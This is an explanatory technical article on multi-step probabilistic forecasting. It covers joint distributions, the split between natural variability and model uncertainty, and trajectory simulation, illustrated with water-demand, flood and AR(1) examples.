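# Natural variability, model uncertainty and joint distributions in multi-step probabilistic forecasts

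## Terms and a running example

A probabilistic forecast attaches probabilities to the values that some future quantity might take. Forecasters of weather, floods, water demand and sea level routinely make such forecasts, usually for a series of future times, such as the next 24 hours or the next 15 days. The future is uncertain partly because the process itself varies and partly because the forecaster knows the process imperfectly, and someone has to decide how much of each kind of uncertainty to include in the forecast. The values at different times also depend on one another, so hourly forecasts that are good individually can still give a bad forecast of the whole day.

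A storage tank at a water utility shows why the dependence matters. Suppose a repair will cut off the inflow for 24 hours. The tank will run dry if total demand over those hours reaches the stored volume, and the operator has to decide beforehand whether to take that risk.

A point forecast gives one number for each hour. If these are expected values, the operator can add up the 24 numbers to get the expected total for the day. Subtracting that total from the volume in store gives the expected margin, but not the chance that demand will use it up. Alvisi and Franchini (2015), in *Assessment of predictive uncertainty within the framework of water demand forecasting*, point out that operators who work from forecasts without probabilities tend to err on the side of caution. Here, that would mean postponing a repair that may have been safe.

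With a separate probability distribution for each hour, the operator can also find the chance that demand between 7 and 8 in the morning will exceed what the outlet main can carry. But 24 such distributions are not enough to find the chance that the tank runs dry, because that also depends on how demand in different hours is related. Suppose the day has only two hours, demand in each is either 10 or 14 thousand cubic metres with equal probability, and the tank holds 26 thousand. These hourly distributions are consistent with several chances of running dry. If a high first hour always brings a high second hour, the total is either 20 or 28 thousand, and the tank runs dry half the time. If the two hours are independent, both are high one time in four, so the tank runs dry a quarter of the time. If a high hour always comes with a low one, the total is always 24 thousand and the tank never runs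 dry.

The formula for the variance of a total has the same gap in it. Writing D(h) for demand in hour h,

Var(D(1) + … + D(24)) = Σ Var(D(h)) + 2 Σ Cov(D(h), D(k)),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of hours with h < k. The hourly distributions supply the 24 variances. They contain none of the 276 covariances.

A joint distribution assigns probabilities to whole days of demand, with all 24 hours taken together. The operator can use it to calculate the chance that the tank runs dry and the chance of any event in a single hour. If the pumps run on a timetable, the tank could empty at nine in the morning even if supply meets demand over the day as a whole. The joint distribution covers this case too, because the operator can follow the water level through each possible day. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) ranks forecast formats by the tasks they can support, with point forecasts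 lowest, then separate distributions for each step, then joint distributions. A higher format is easy to convert to a lower one, but the reverse requires an assumption about dependence that the lower format does not contain. *PathFM* (2026), which presents a machine-learned model for generating whole paths, makes the same point about sums, maxima and events that depend on the path. In its tests on real data, existing models with accurate distributions at each step could still get the dependence between steps wrong.

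### The parts of a forecast

The predictand is the real quantity that the forecaster is trying to forecast, as distinct from the model's output. For Alvisi and Franchini, it is the average hourly water demand in a distribution network, in the next hour or in one of the following 24. Lead time is the time from now to a given forecast step, so a forecast made at midnight of demand at 6 a.m. has a lead time of six hours. The horizon is the whole span of steps. In *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, the horizon has H steps, and a probabilistic model estimates the distribution of future values either for each step or jointly over all of them.

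A marginal distribution is the distribution for one step alone. The joint distribution covers all steps together, including how they depend on each other. Specialists in forecast verification use "joint distribution" differently. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Forecast Verification Glossary* uses it to mean the distribution of forecasts together with observations. According to the glossary, this distribution contains everything relevant to verification "except for time relationships", which are what the tank operator is missing.

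Forecasters usually represent a joint distribution by samples rather than by a formula. A trajectory is one simulated path of the predictand over the whole horizon, such as one possible day of hourly demand. An ensemble is a set of trajectories intended as samples from the forecast distribution, and each trajectory in it is a member. Weather forecasters use the same approach at a much larger scale. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes its task as sampling from the joint distribution over 15-day weather trajectories with six-hour steps, where each sample adds a member to the ensemble.

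Forecasters can estimate the probability of an event from an ensemble by counting the trajectories in which it occurs. If the tank runs dry in 90 of 1,000 trajectories, the estimated chance of failure is 9 per cent. Kley-Holsteg and Ziel (2020), in *Probabilistic Multi-Step-Ahead Short-Term Water Demand Forecasting with Lasso*, did this with 1,000 simulated paths for a German supplier with around a million customers, and their estimate for a hypothetical tank came close to the observed frequency. The World Meteorological Organization's *Guidelines on Ensemble Prediction Systems and Forecasting* (2012) recommend the share of members as a practical estimate, but warn that it assumes the model produces the event about as often as it occurs in reality. Forecasters should therefore compare such probabilities with observed frequencies over many cases.

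### Where the uncertainty comes from

Natural variability is the spread of outcomes, given the information the forecast uses, that would remain even if the forecaster knew the process's law and parameters. For example, a utility that knew the exact law of its customers' demand, with every parameter, still would not know tomorrow's demand, because it would not know when each household will run a bath.

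By the last clause of that definition, natural variability depends on what the forecaster knows. A factory that fills its basins once a month adds to the natural variability of demand as long as the forecaster has no notice of it. Once the factory announces its withdrawals, the forecaster can treat them as an input, and the spread shrinks although nothing about the factory has changed. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, notes more generally that people often call this kind of uncertainty irreducible, but measuring further features can reduce it. Collecting more records of the same kind does not reduce it.

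Estimation uncertainty is uncertainty about a model's parameters that comes from fitting them to limited data. A longer record reduces it. Kley-Holsteg and Ziel fitted their model to four years of hourly records, and their procedure kept 147 of 856 candidate features for the expected demand. Another four years of records from the same city would presumably have led to a somewhat different selection, with different weights.

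Model error is the difference between the model's form and the real process, and more data alone does not remove it. If demand rises more steeply as temperatures climb in a heatwave, but the model allows only a straight-line response to temperature, a longer record will improve the estimate of the best straight line without capturing the curve.

In practice, the boundaries between natural variability, estimation uncertainty and model error are not sharp. Kley-Holsteg and Ziel report that their model had trouble with certain holidays and some periods in summer. Holidays are rare, so estimation uncertainty may explain part of the trouble. Because their model had no weather inputs, the effect of a hot day counts as natural variability. If they had included temperature in the wrong form, the same misses would count as model error. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the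 boundary between chance and ignorance "itself a modeling choice".

Much of the literature uses two words for these three things. "Aleatoric" means relating to chance and usually refers to natural variability. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and covers estimation uncertainty and often model error. Both words are used loosely. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found that machine-learning researchers had defined epistemic uncertainty using different quantities, including densities, information measures and variances, and often did not clearly distinguish a model's predictions from the process that generates the data.

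More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although the term is most commonly defined as the part that more data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a counterexample in which an unknown quantity with two possible values completely determines the outcome, so none of the uncertainty comes from chance. The data that the forecaster ordinarily collects contain no information about this quantity, so collecting more of them does not help, but a single observation of another kind would reveal it. The example is artificial and proves only that such uncertainty can exist. In a similar practical case, a utility whose records contain only mild summers will not learn how its customers behave at 40 degrees by collecting more records of mild summers. This is a good reason to distinguish model error from estimation uncertainty. *The frame problem in quantitative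 practice* also treats doubt about whether the variables and the class of model are adequate as a separate category, and lists some of its other names, including model-form uncertainty, deep uncertainty and, among economists, Knightian uncertainty.

### "Emulation" and "ensemble"

Hydrologists use the term emulation uncertainty for uncertainty about how well a model of any kind imitates reality. Kley-Holsteg and Ziel apply it to all uncertainty that arises in collecting data and building the model, including measurement errors, uncertain parameters and doubts about the model's structure. Alvisi and Franchini define it more precisely using a scatter plot of past hours, with forecast demand on one axis and real demand on the other. Emulation uncertainty is then the spread of the forecasts made for hours with the same real demand, and it helps in assessing the model. An operator, however, has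 a forecast and wants to know the real demand. The relevant spread is then that of the real demands that followed the same forecast, which Alvisi and Franchini call predictive uncertainty. More generally, the predictive distribution is the distribution of the real future value given everything known, after averaging over what is uncertain in the model.

Before the vocabulary settled, the hydrologist Ezio Todini gave this contrast two names in successive years. *Predictive Uncertainty in Hydrological Forecasting* (Todini, 2009) contrasts predictive uncertainty with "total model uncertainty", and *Predictive Uncertainty in Flood Forecasting and Emergency Management* (Todini, 2010) contrasts it with "emulation uncertainty". Hydrologists and statisticians have not always agreed on which sources of uncertainty the issued forecast should express.

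In statistics and machine learning, an emulator is more specifically a fast substitute for a slow simulator or for an observed system. One run of a climate model may take weeks on a supercomputer, so researchers run it a limited number of times, fit a statistical model or a neural network to the results, and use the fitted model to approximate further runs in seconds. An emulator can match its simulator almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to the climate if the simulator is a poor guide too. The hydrologists' term covers the difference between a model and reality, whereas the first thing to check about an emulator is usually how closely it matches another model.

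"Ensemble" has a similar problem. Besher and colleagues distinguish between building an ensemble of forecasting models and drawing an ensemble of forecasts from a single model. Climate scientists make finer distinctions. A figure caption by the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, describes three types: an initial-condition ensemble, which runs one model several times from slightly different starting points; a perturbed-physics ensemble, which varies the parameters within one model; and a multi-model ensemble. The spread means something different in each. According to *Chapter 7* of a primer by the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), running one model from slightly different starting points helps capture the climate's natural variability, while comparing models reveals discrepancies between them.

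Operational weather services mix these designs. According to the WMO guidelines, they start the model from slightly altered conditions, often alter its physics slightly, and in some systems use more than one model. A plot labelled "ensemble spread" can therefore combine natural variability, parameter uncertainty and disagreement between models in unknown proportions. The term "ensemble" is best kept for trajectories meant as samples from one forecast distribution, and "multi-model ensemble" for trajectories from several models.

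### A toy process for demand

Real demand models are too big to work through by hand. A much smaller process has the one property that matters most for the tank. Let X(h) be the deviation of demand in hour h from what is normal for that hour, so that the morning peak and the quiet of the night are already out of the picture. The deviation follows

X(h) = 0.8 X(h−1) + e(h), for h = 1, 2, …, 24, with X(0) = 0.

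The term e(h) is a random shock with a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean zero and variance one, so one unit of X is one standard deviation of an hourly shock. The shocks are independent, so knowing the shock in one hour does not help predict the shock in any other. The condition X(0) = 0 means that demand is at its normal level when the forecaster makes the forecast. The horizon is 24 steps.

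One high hour makes the next likely to be high because four fifths of the excess over normal demand carries over. The new shock is as likely to push demand down as up, but only a sizeable downward shock can cancel the remaining excess. The same holds for low hours. The shocks are independent of one another, so all the persistence comes from the carry-over, and it fades because only part of the excess carries over each hour. High hours therefore tend to come in runs, and such a run drains a tank. In a real network, demand can stay high because hot weather lasts for several hours or because a burst pipe leaks until someone repairs it (the readings that Alvisi and Franchini used included leakage).

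Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), because each value depends on the one before it. Alvisi and Franchini use an AR(1) model for how average demand persists from day to day. Kley-Holsteg and Ziel let demand depend on demand in each of the previous 361 hours and in some earlier ones. They call this part of their model the "short-term memory" of the process, and it was the most influential part.

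All three sources of uncertainty can arise in the toy process. If a forecaster knows the formula and the coefficient of 0.8, only the shocks make the forecast uncertain, and the spread they cause is natural variability. A forecaster who has to estimate the coefficient from a short record might get 0.7 from one month and 0.85 from another, which adds estimation uncertainty. If the carry-over were actually weaker at night than by day, a model with a single coefficient would also have model error. A longer record would not remove this error, because the estimate would converge to a compromise that was wrong for both day and night.

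## Deciding what the forecast distribution should represent

A forecaster who fits the toy process to a short record is uncertain about both the future random shocks and the coefficient. The forecast distribution given to the tank operator could represent only the shocks, or it could also include the uncertainty about the coefficient. Hydrologists developed most of the arguments about this choice in flood forecasting, and water-demand forecasters later adopted their terms.

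### The real level and the model's level

Todini (2010), in *Quantification of Uncertainty Using Bayesian Approaches*, a set of lecture slides, asks whether flood damage will occur when the forecast level overtops the dykes or when the actual level does. The answer is obvious, but it settles which distribution a flood manager needs. Coccia (2011), in *Analysis and Developments of Uncertainty Processors for Real Time Flood Forecasting*, a doctoral thesis that Todini supervised, puts the argument in terms of losses. Let y be the real water level at some future time and ŷ the model's forecast of it. The loss U(y) is zero as long as y stays below the top of the dyke, and above that it depends on how far y exceeds it. A manager who wants to compare actions by their expected loss has to calculate

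E[U] = ∫ U(y) p(y | ŷ) dy.

The loss depends on y, so the manager needs the probabilities of y. The forecast ŷ is only information about y. Accordingly, Coccia and Todini (2011), in *Recent developments in predictive uncertainty assessment*, treat forecasts as "pseudo-measurements" of the future.

With this distribution, the model's reliability affects the decision. Coccia and Todini (2010), in the discussion version of the same paper, compare two models that give the same expected level but differ in accuracy. Suppose the dyke is 10 metres high, both models give an expected level of 9 metres, and the forecast distributions are normal with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 metre. The chance of flooding is about 2 per cent under the better model and 16 per cent under the worse one. A manager who issues an alert whenever the chance exceeds 15 per cent would issue one only with the worse model.

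In later slides, Todini, in *Can meteorological ensembles be usefully used in water resources management?*, works out what a reservoir operator should do. Releasing water in advance costs a certain amount per unit, c, and any overflow costs a larger amount per unit, k. If the forecast volume is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reservoir holds M, the release with the lowest expected cost is

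r = μ − M + σ Φ⁻¹(1 − c/k),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If overflow costs ten times as much as release, the last factor is 1.28, so each extra unit of σ calls for 1.28 more units of release. A forecaster who leaves out part of the uncertainty therefore causes the operator to release too little. Todini reports a simulation of Lake Como over the 15 years from 1981 to 1995, in which management based on predictive distributions cut the number of days with levels of 120 cm or more from 133 to 54. The comparison is with the historical operation of the lake, so some of the gain may come from better optimisation and not from the distributions.

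*Answers to Referee #1 comments* (2011) accepts a referee's objection that the observed river level is not the actual level, but puts the error of a reading at 2 to 3 centimetres, which hardly affects flood decisions. Discharge values are less accurate because hydrologists usually infer them from the level, with errors of up to 30 per cent. If a forecaster uses inferred discharge as the predictand, the forecast distribution includes these errors as well as the river's own variability.

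### How the terms changed their meaning

Krzysztofowicz (1999), in *Bayesian Forecasting via Deterministic Model*, started from the premise that rational decision-making requires a probability distribution for the total uncertainty about the predictand, given all available information and knowledge. He described two ways to get this distribution from a model that produces a single estimate. The first is to estimate the distribution of the predictand directly, given the model's output. The second is to describe the uncertainty in the inputs and the uncertainty in the model separately, then integrate them into one predictive distribution.

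*Hydrologic Uncertainty Processor for Probabilistic River Forecasting*, by Herr and Krzysztofowicz, models two sources of uncertainty. It uses a prior density for the "natural uncertainty" about the actual river stage and a family of likelihood functions for the second source. Todini continued this line of work in 2008 with the Model Conditional Processor, which uses past pairs of forecasts and observations to estimate p(y | ŷ), the distribution of the observed value y given the forecast ŷ.

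Todini also named the quantity that hydrologists were confusing with predictive uncertainty. In his 2010 slides he calls it "validation uncertainty" and defines it as the distribution of the model's predicted value given the observed value. He adds that nobody can use it for future times, because the observations do not exist yet. In the abstract that uses the name "emulation uncertainty", Todini (2010) also assigns it to model verification. Alvisi and Franchini credit him with a matching definition, which they illustrate with their scatter plot, so Todini mainly uses "emulation uncertainty" to mean the spread of ŷ given y.

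The difference between the two distributions can be large. Suppose real demand, measured as a deviation from its mean, is normal with variance 1, and the forecast equals real demand plus an independent normal error with variance 0.25. For hours with a given real demand, the forecasts centre on that demand with a standard deviation of 0.5. For hours with a forecast of 2, real demand has a standard deviation of 0.45 and a mean of only 1.6, because a high forecast often results from a positive error. The chance that demand exceeds 2 is then 19 per cent, but an operator who centred a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the forecast would calculate 50 per cent.

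Alvisi and Franchini also use "emulation uncertainty" more broadly, for all uncertainty in the data and the model, and they credit this usage to Todini as well. Kley-Holsteg and Ziel kept only this broader sense. They also changed the meaning of prediction uncertainty, identifying it with the natural variability of the demand process, whereas Alvisi and Franchini describe a predictive distribution that includes the natural unpredictability of the real value.

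The distinction between reality and the model's output had become a different one, between natural variability and the modeller's ignorance. If a forecaster replaces a good model of a river with a poor one that uses the same information, p(y | ŷ) becomes wider, but the river's natural variability does not change.

### Three positions

Kley-Holsteg and Ziel hold that forecasters should quantify emulation uncertainty but "marginalize" it, issuing only the expected natural variability of demand, which they regard as the quantity that matters to practitioners. Statistics offers a stronger argument for this position. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), following work by Gneiting and colleagues in 2007, states that any forecaster should aim for a distribution F equal to the true distribution G that generates the data. G does not depend on the length of the utility's records, so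 an analyst with ten years of records for a town and another with one year are both aiming at the same G. Widening the forecast to allow for a short record moves the forecast away from G.

The main reason to issue the full predictive distribution is that the operator must decide how to prepare for a single day of demand, and if the tank runs dry, the damage is the same whether the forecast missed because of a chance run of high hours or because the estimated mean was too low. Leaving out estimation uncertainty also treats the parameter estimate as exactly right, which the forecaster knows is false.

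Others want the two parts reported separately, because a single distribution doesn't show whether further work could change it. If a utility has a week before the repair, a 10 per cent chance of failure may be worth investigating if it comes from ignorance, but is not if it comes from the habits of a million customers. According to Todini's slides, anyone trying to improve a model must separate the effects of its structure, parameters, measurements and starting conditions, but someone using a sound predictive distribution to make a decision need not.

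### What averaging does to uncertainty

Coccia's thesis gives the predictive distribution as an integral. Write θ for the unknown parameters, D for the past data and x for the current inputs. Then

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

For each value of θ, the first factor is the distribution that y would have if that value were correct. The second factor is the probability of that value given the data. The integral mixes all these distributions in proportion to their probability. The parameter disappears from the formula, but the spread that it causes stays in the result, as the variance shows:

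Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ]),

where the outer expectation and variance are over θ given D. The first term is the average natural variability. The second comes from not knowing where the distribution should be centred, and it is never negative.

The smallest useful example is a normal quantity with unknown mean μ and known variance σ². A forecaster has n = 25 independent observations and no other information about μ. Given these data, μ is normal around the sample mean with variance σ²/25. The next observation equals μ plus an independent shock with variance σ², so its predictive variance is

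σ² + σ²/25 = σ²(1 + 1/n) = 1.04σ².

If averaging had removed the uncertainty about μ, the forecast variance would have been σ². A forecast that represents only natural variability is exactly right when the forecaster knows the parameters and approximately right when data are plentiful. With 25 observations, its standard deviation is only 2 per cent too small.

How much data is plentiful depends on the event, however. Suppose the forecast covers 24 future hours with independent shocks of variance σ² and the same unknown mean, estimated from n = 25 observations. An error in the estimated mean shifts every hour in the same direction, so the hours are correlated in the predictive distribution even though the shocks are not. Each of the 276 pairs of hours has a covariance of 0.04σ², which counts twice in the variance of the total. Together the pairs add 22.08σ² to the 24.96σ² from the single hours,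 giving a variance of 47.04σ², against 24σ² from the shocks alone. In general, estimating the mean multiplies the variance of one hour by 1 + 1/n and the variance of the 24-hour total by 1 + 24/n.

| Observations | Variance of one hour, relative to natural variability alone | Variance of 24-hour total, relative to natural variability alone | Real coverage of a "95%" interval without estimation uncertainty: one hour | The same for the total |
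|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 7.00 | 92.0% | 54.1% |
| 25 | 1.04 | 1.96 | 94.5% | 83.8% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.24 | 94.9% | 92.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 1.024 | 95.0% | 94.7% |

With 25 observations, an operator who checked the hourly forecasts would probably notice nothing wrong, but the intervals for the total, which determines whether the tank runs dry, would miss about one day in six instead of one in twenty. These coverages are averages over many possible records. A utility that estimates the mean once and uses it all year repeats the same estimation error every day, so its own coverage could be better or much worse.

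Todini's slides report that averaging over the parameters of a flood model made little difference compared with using the best-fitting set. He explains that nearly best parameters produce similar predictions, while bad ones have very low probability. This supports using the best-fitting set as a shortcut for the distribution at a single time step, but gives weaker support for using it for a total or a maximum over many steps, where small shared errors accumulate.

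The opposite mistake is to include only the spread due to the parameters and leave out natural variability. Todini argues that Generalized Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE), a method in hydrology, does this. As he describes it, GLUE adds up the weights of the parameter sets whose predicted level falls below a threshold, and uses the sum as the probability that the level will stay below it. In the normal example, with ordinary Bayesian weights, the variance would be 0.04σ² instead of 1.04σ², and the interval would be about a fifth of the proper width. GLUE users can choose weights that give a wider spread, but the width then depends on that choice.

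Kley-Holsteg and Ziel recommend issuing the "expected" natural variability, and Coccia similarly writes that forecasting requires the expected value of the conditional density. If "expected" is taken literally, the forecaster averages the natural-variability distributions over θ. This average is the integral that gives the full predictive distribution. The recommended procedure is therefore sound, but Kley-Holsteg and Ziel are wrong to describe its result as natural variability only, because it also includes uncertainty about θ.

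The word "full" is also an overstatement, because the integral covers only the values of θ within one form of model. If demand responds to heat in a way that no value of θ can reproduce, the predictive distribution omits the resulting error. Coccia proposes adding "dummy" parameters to represent errors in the model, measurements and starting conditions, and averaging over those too. Alternatively, a forecaster can estimate p(y | ŷ) from the model's past performance, which reflects the combined effect of all its errors. This requires the future to resemble the past.

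### Why the boundary moves with information

In the toy process, a forecaster who knows the law and the current hour's demand can forecast the next hour's demand with a variance of 1. One who knows the law but has no current reading must use the long-run distribution, which has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.8²) = 2.78. Neither is uncertain about any parameter, so by the definition used here the whole spread is natural variability in both cases, even though a meter reading would reduce the second forecaster's variance by almost two thirds.

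*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a coin toss, which someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict better than chance.

Chaotic systems are an extreme case. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. The rule involves no chance, but any error in the starting value doubles at every step. After ten steps the error has grown by a factor of 1,024, so if a forecaster knows the starting value only to within a thousandth, the tenth result is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

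Under the definition used here, this uncertainty counts as natural variability, though some would call it epistemic because a better instrument would reduce it. The predictive distribution is the same under either label. But if natural variability meant only chance in the process itself, it would be zero here, and a forecaster told to represent nothing else would have to issue a single number, which would almost always be wrong.

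The same problem arises in weather models. A model with grid points 10 kilometres apart cannot represent a plume of rising air a few hundred metres wide, so it estimates the combined effect of such plumes from averages over the grid. Some authors call the resulting uncertainty model uncertainty, because a finer grid would represent the plumes. Others call it aleatoric, because the averages the model uses are compatible with many arrangements of plumes. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states that, in general, a richer model can resolve what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise by tracking more variables.

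An instruction to issue only natural variability is incomplete unless it specifies the information and the model to use. The predictive distribution also depends on both, but it includes all of the spread, so the forecaster does not have to decide which part is chance.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues proposed choosing among forecasts by maximising sharpness subject to calibration, a criterion that does not use the labels. Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distribution is, and it does not depend on the outcomes.

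Calibration rules out forecasts that are too narrow, such as the one with variance σ² in the normal example. Over many possible records, only a normal forecast centred on the sample mean with variance 1.04σ² gives every interval its stated coverage. Adding a safety margin to that variance would make the intervals too wide, so they would contain the outcome more often than stated.

Calibration alone does not reward forecasters for using more information, so sharpness is also needed. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares climatology, the long-run distribution of the predictand, with an ideal weather model that makes perfect use of current data. Both are calibrated, and they differ in sharpness only because they use different information. The same is true of the two forecasters of the toy process, with variances of 2.78 and 1, and the operator should prefer the one with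 variance 1. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) discusses tests that also favour the competing forecaster with the most information.

Whether a forecaster should aim for F = G also depends on the information available. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) notes that Gneiting and colleagues took the ideal forecast to be the true distribution, which is perhaps best understood as the distribution given the largest available set of information. Later work defines an ideal forecast relative to a particular information set. A utility with 25 observations does not know the true mean, so its ideal forecast is p(y | x, D), which includes estimation uncertainty, provided that the model and the prior probabilities for θ are right. The forecast would approach G if the utility learned the parameters.

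The criterion has a technical weakness, because calibration and sharpness each have several definitions. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) proves that a probabilistically calibrated forecaster, whose intervals have their stated coverage overall, cannot be sharper than the ideal forecaster if sharpness is measured by average variance. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) constructs a probabilistically calibrated forecaster that is slightly less sharp than the ideal by average variance (37/432 against 36/432), as the proof requires, but sharper by entropy, another measure of spread. Under a weaker kind of calibration, which compares only the long-run mix of forecasts with the long-run mix of outcomes, a forecaster can appear sharper than the ideal by both measures.

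Requiring autocalibration, which is a stricter condition, removes much of the difficulty. Forecasts are autocalibrated if the outcomes follow a given distribution across all the occasions when the forecaster issued it. According to *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, choosing the sharpest autocalibrated forecast is equivalent to choosing the one with the lowest expected loss. Operators can therefore use the criterion as a guide, but anyone claiming that one forecast is both calibrated and sharper than another needs to state which kind of calibration and which measure of sharpness they are using.

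### When to report the parts separately

Suppose postponing the repair costs 3 units and running the tank dry costs 20. If the tank has a 10 per cent chance of running dry during the repair, going ahead has an expected cost of 2, so the operator should go ahead. If the 10 per cent is all natural variability, a study of past demand is worth nothing. But suppose it is an average over two possible demand laws, one with probability 3/4 under which the tank cannot run dry, and one with probability 1/4 under which it runs dry 40 per cent of the time. A study that identified the right law would let the operator go ahead in the first case and postpone in the second. The expected cost would fall to 0.75, so the study is worth up to 1.25 units.

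The split also matters if the utility plans 20 such repairs. Either way, it should expect two failures on average. If the risk is all natural variability and the repairs are independent, the number will usually be close to two. If the doubt is about the demand law, there will probably be no failures, but there is a one-in-four chance of about eight. A joint predictive distribution for all 20 repairs would already include this difference, but a separate 10 per cent failure probability for each repair would not.

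In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues criticise the usual split as incoherent but still find it useful to ask which uncertainty new data would reduce. They propose starting from the decision and measuring uncertainty by the expected loss of the best available action. For a point forecast with squared-error loss, this measure is the variance. For the tank operator, it is the 2 units of expected cost in the repair example, and the value of a study is the expected reduction in that cost.

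More data can be worth collecting for one user of a forecast but not for another. In the normal example, extending the record from 25 to 100 observations narrows the interval for a single hour by only 1.5 per cent, but it narrows the interval for the 24-hour total by about 20 per cent.

Forecasters who report separate figures for aleatoric and estimation uncertainty should state which measure they use, because the figures do not always add up. In the normal example the variances add exactly, 1 + 0.04 = 1.04, but the standard deviations do not, since the parts are 1 and 0.2 and the total is 1.02. The estimation variance, σ²/n, also depends on the noise, because a mean is harder to estimate from noisier data. *Position* (2025) cites a finding that even a linear model's prediction interval does not divide additively into aleatoric and estimation uncertainty, and concludes that no exact split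 is possible. That conclusion is too strong as a general statement, because the variance splits exactly in the normal example.

The value of more data also depends on where they come from. More records of mild summers don't help with extreme heat. A record with an occasional hot day can help, but it may have to be long. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives an example in which only a small share s of the observations comes from the conditions that matter, and the number of observations needed before they help grows in proportion to 1/s. If one day in 500 is hot enough to show how a utility's customers behave in extreme heat, this suggests that the utility needs at least several hundred days of records to learn much about that behaviour. It would probably learn more from the hourly readings of a similar town that has already had a heatwave than from another year of its own.

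## Simulating trajectories that keep the steps connected

The tank operator needs a joint distribution for all 24 hours, whichever kinds of uncertainty the forecast includes. A model that forecasts only one hour ahead can produce one. The forecaster simulates the next hour, treats the result as a meter reading, simulates the hour after that, and so on to the end of the day. Repeating this many times gives an ensemble. If every trajectory uses the same fitted parameters, the ensemble represents only natural variability. To include estimation uncertainty as well, the forecaster can draw new parameters for each trajectory.

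### The procedure

For the toy process, the forecaster takes these steps:

1. Start from the latest reading, X(0) = 0.
2. Draw a shock e(1) from the standard normal distribution and compute X(1) = 0.8 X(0) + e(1).
3. Draw a new shock e(2) and compute X(2) = 0.8 X(1) + e(2), using the simulated value of X(1).
4. Continue in the same way up to X(24). These 24 values form one trajectory.
5. Go back to X(0) = 0 and repeat with new shocks until there are M trajectories.

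Suppose the first four shocks are 1.2, −0.3, 0.5 and −1.1. Demand in the first hour is then 1.2 above normal. Four fifths of that carries over, so the second hour is 0.96 − 0.3 = 0.66 above normal even though its own shock is negative. The third hour is 1.03 above normal and the fourth is 0.28 below.

The forecaster has to feed the simulated value, not the expected one, into the next step. In the toy process the expected deviation is zero in every hour, so feeding that back would produce trajectories made up of the shocks alone. Their standard deviation would stay at 1 each hour instead of rising to 1.67 over the day. The 24-hour total would have a standard deviation of 4.9, less than a quarter of the correct figure.

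Simulating a real demand model requires keeping track of more past values. For the fifth hour of a forecast from Kley-Holsteg and Ziel's model, four of the previous 361 hourly values are simulated and 357 are measured. The variance of each shock depends on the time of day and week and on the squares of earlier shocks, so a large shock tends to be followed by others in the same trajectory. The simulation therefore has to carry both the simulated demand and the simulated shocks into later steps.

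*Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (Kley-Holsteg, 2026), a follow-up study on scheduling a utility's pumps, draws the shocks from normal distributions whose mean and variance change with the calendar, recent demand and the weather. Forecasters can instead pick shocks at random from the model's past one-step errors, which avoids assuming a normal distribution. If they pick from all past errors alike, however, the shocks are as large on a quiet night as during the morning peak.

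### Why each trajectory is a draw from the joint distribution

Any joint distribution of H values can be written as a product of one-step distributions:

p(y₁, …, y_H) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · … · p(y_H | y₁, …, y_{H−1}).

Every factor is also conditional on what the forecaster knows at the start, which the formula omits for brevity. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whether or not the values are normally distributed and however many earlier values each one depends on.

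The simulation works through this product from left to right. It draws y₁ from the first factor, then y₂ from its distribution given that y₁, and so on. The probability density of a whole path is the product of the densities at each step, which is the joint density. Each trajectory is therefore one draw from the joint distribution if the one-step distributions are right.

In the toy process, each factor is a normal distribution with mean 0.8 times the previous value and variance 1, because earlier values don't improve the prediction once the previous one is known. River forecasters have used the same structure. *On time-horizons based post-processing of flow forecasts* (Reggiani, Biondi and Todini, 2024) describes a later version of Krzysztofowicz's system that builds its joint forecast of river levels from "transition densities", in which each level depends on the one before.

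*A barycenter-based approach for the multi-model ensembling of subseasonal forecasts* (Le Coz, Tantet and colleagues, 2023) represents an ensemble of N members as a distribution with N possible outcomes, each with probability 1/N. Each outcome is a complete time series covering every lead time, so a forecaster can estimate the probability of an event by counting the trajectories in which it occurs.

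The same applies to any quantity g that depends on the whole path, such as the total, the maximum or the hour in which the tank runs dry. The forecaster calculates g for each trajectory and only then summarises the results:

E[g(Y)] ≈ (1/M) · (g(y⁽¹⁾) + … + g(y⁽ᴹ⁾)).

Summarising each hour before adding up the day gives a different answer. A planner who wants a total that only one day in ten will exceed might add up the 90th percentiles of the 24 hourly distributions. In the toy process this comes to 49.1 units above normal, which the daily total exceeds on just one day in a hundred. The 90th percentile of the daily total is only 27.0.

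Kley-Holsteg's pump study shows how this works for a real tank. The demand forecast consists of 1,000 trajectories over 36 hours. In each one, the stored volume follows a simple balance:

next volume = current volume + water pumped in − demand.

The amount a pump delivers depends on the water level in the tank, and the level depends on all the demand so far, so the calculation has to follow each trajectory separately.

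The study also uses summed demand to set the lower limits for storage, which are meant to cover what customers would use if the pumps failed and staff needed up to an hour to intervene. Kley-Holsteg sets the limit at the average of the highest 5 per cent of simulated totals for that period. With 1,000 equally weighted trajectories, that is the average of the 50 largest totals.

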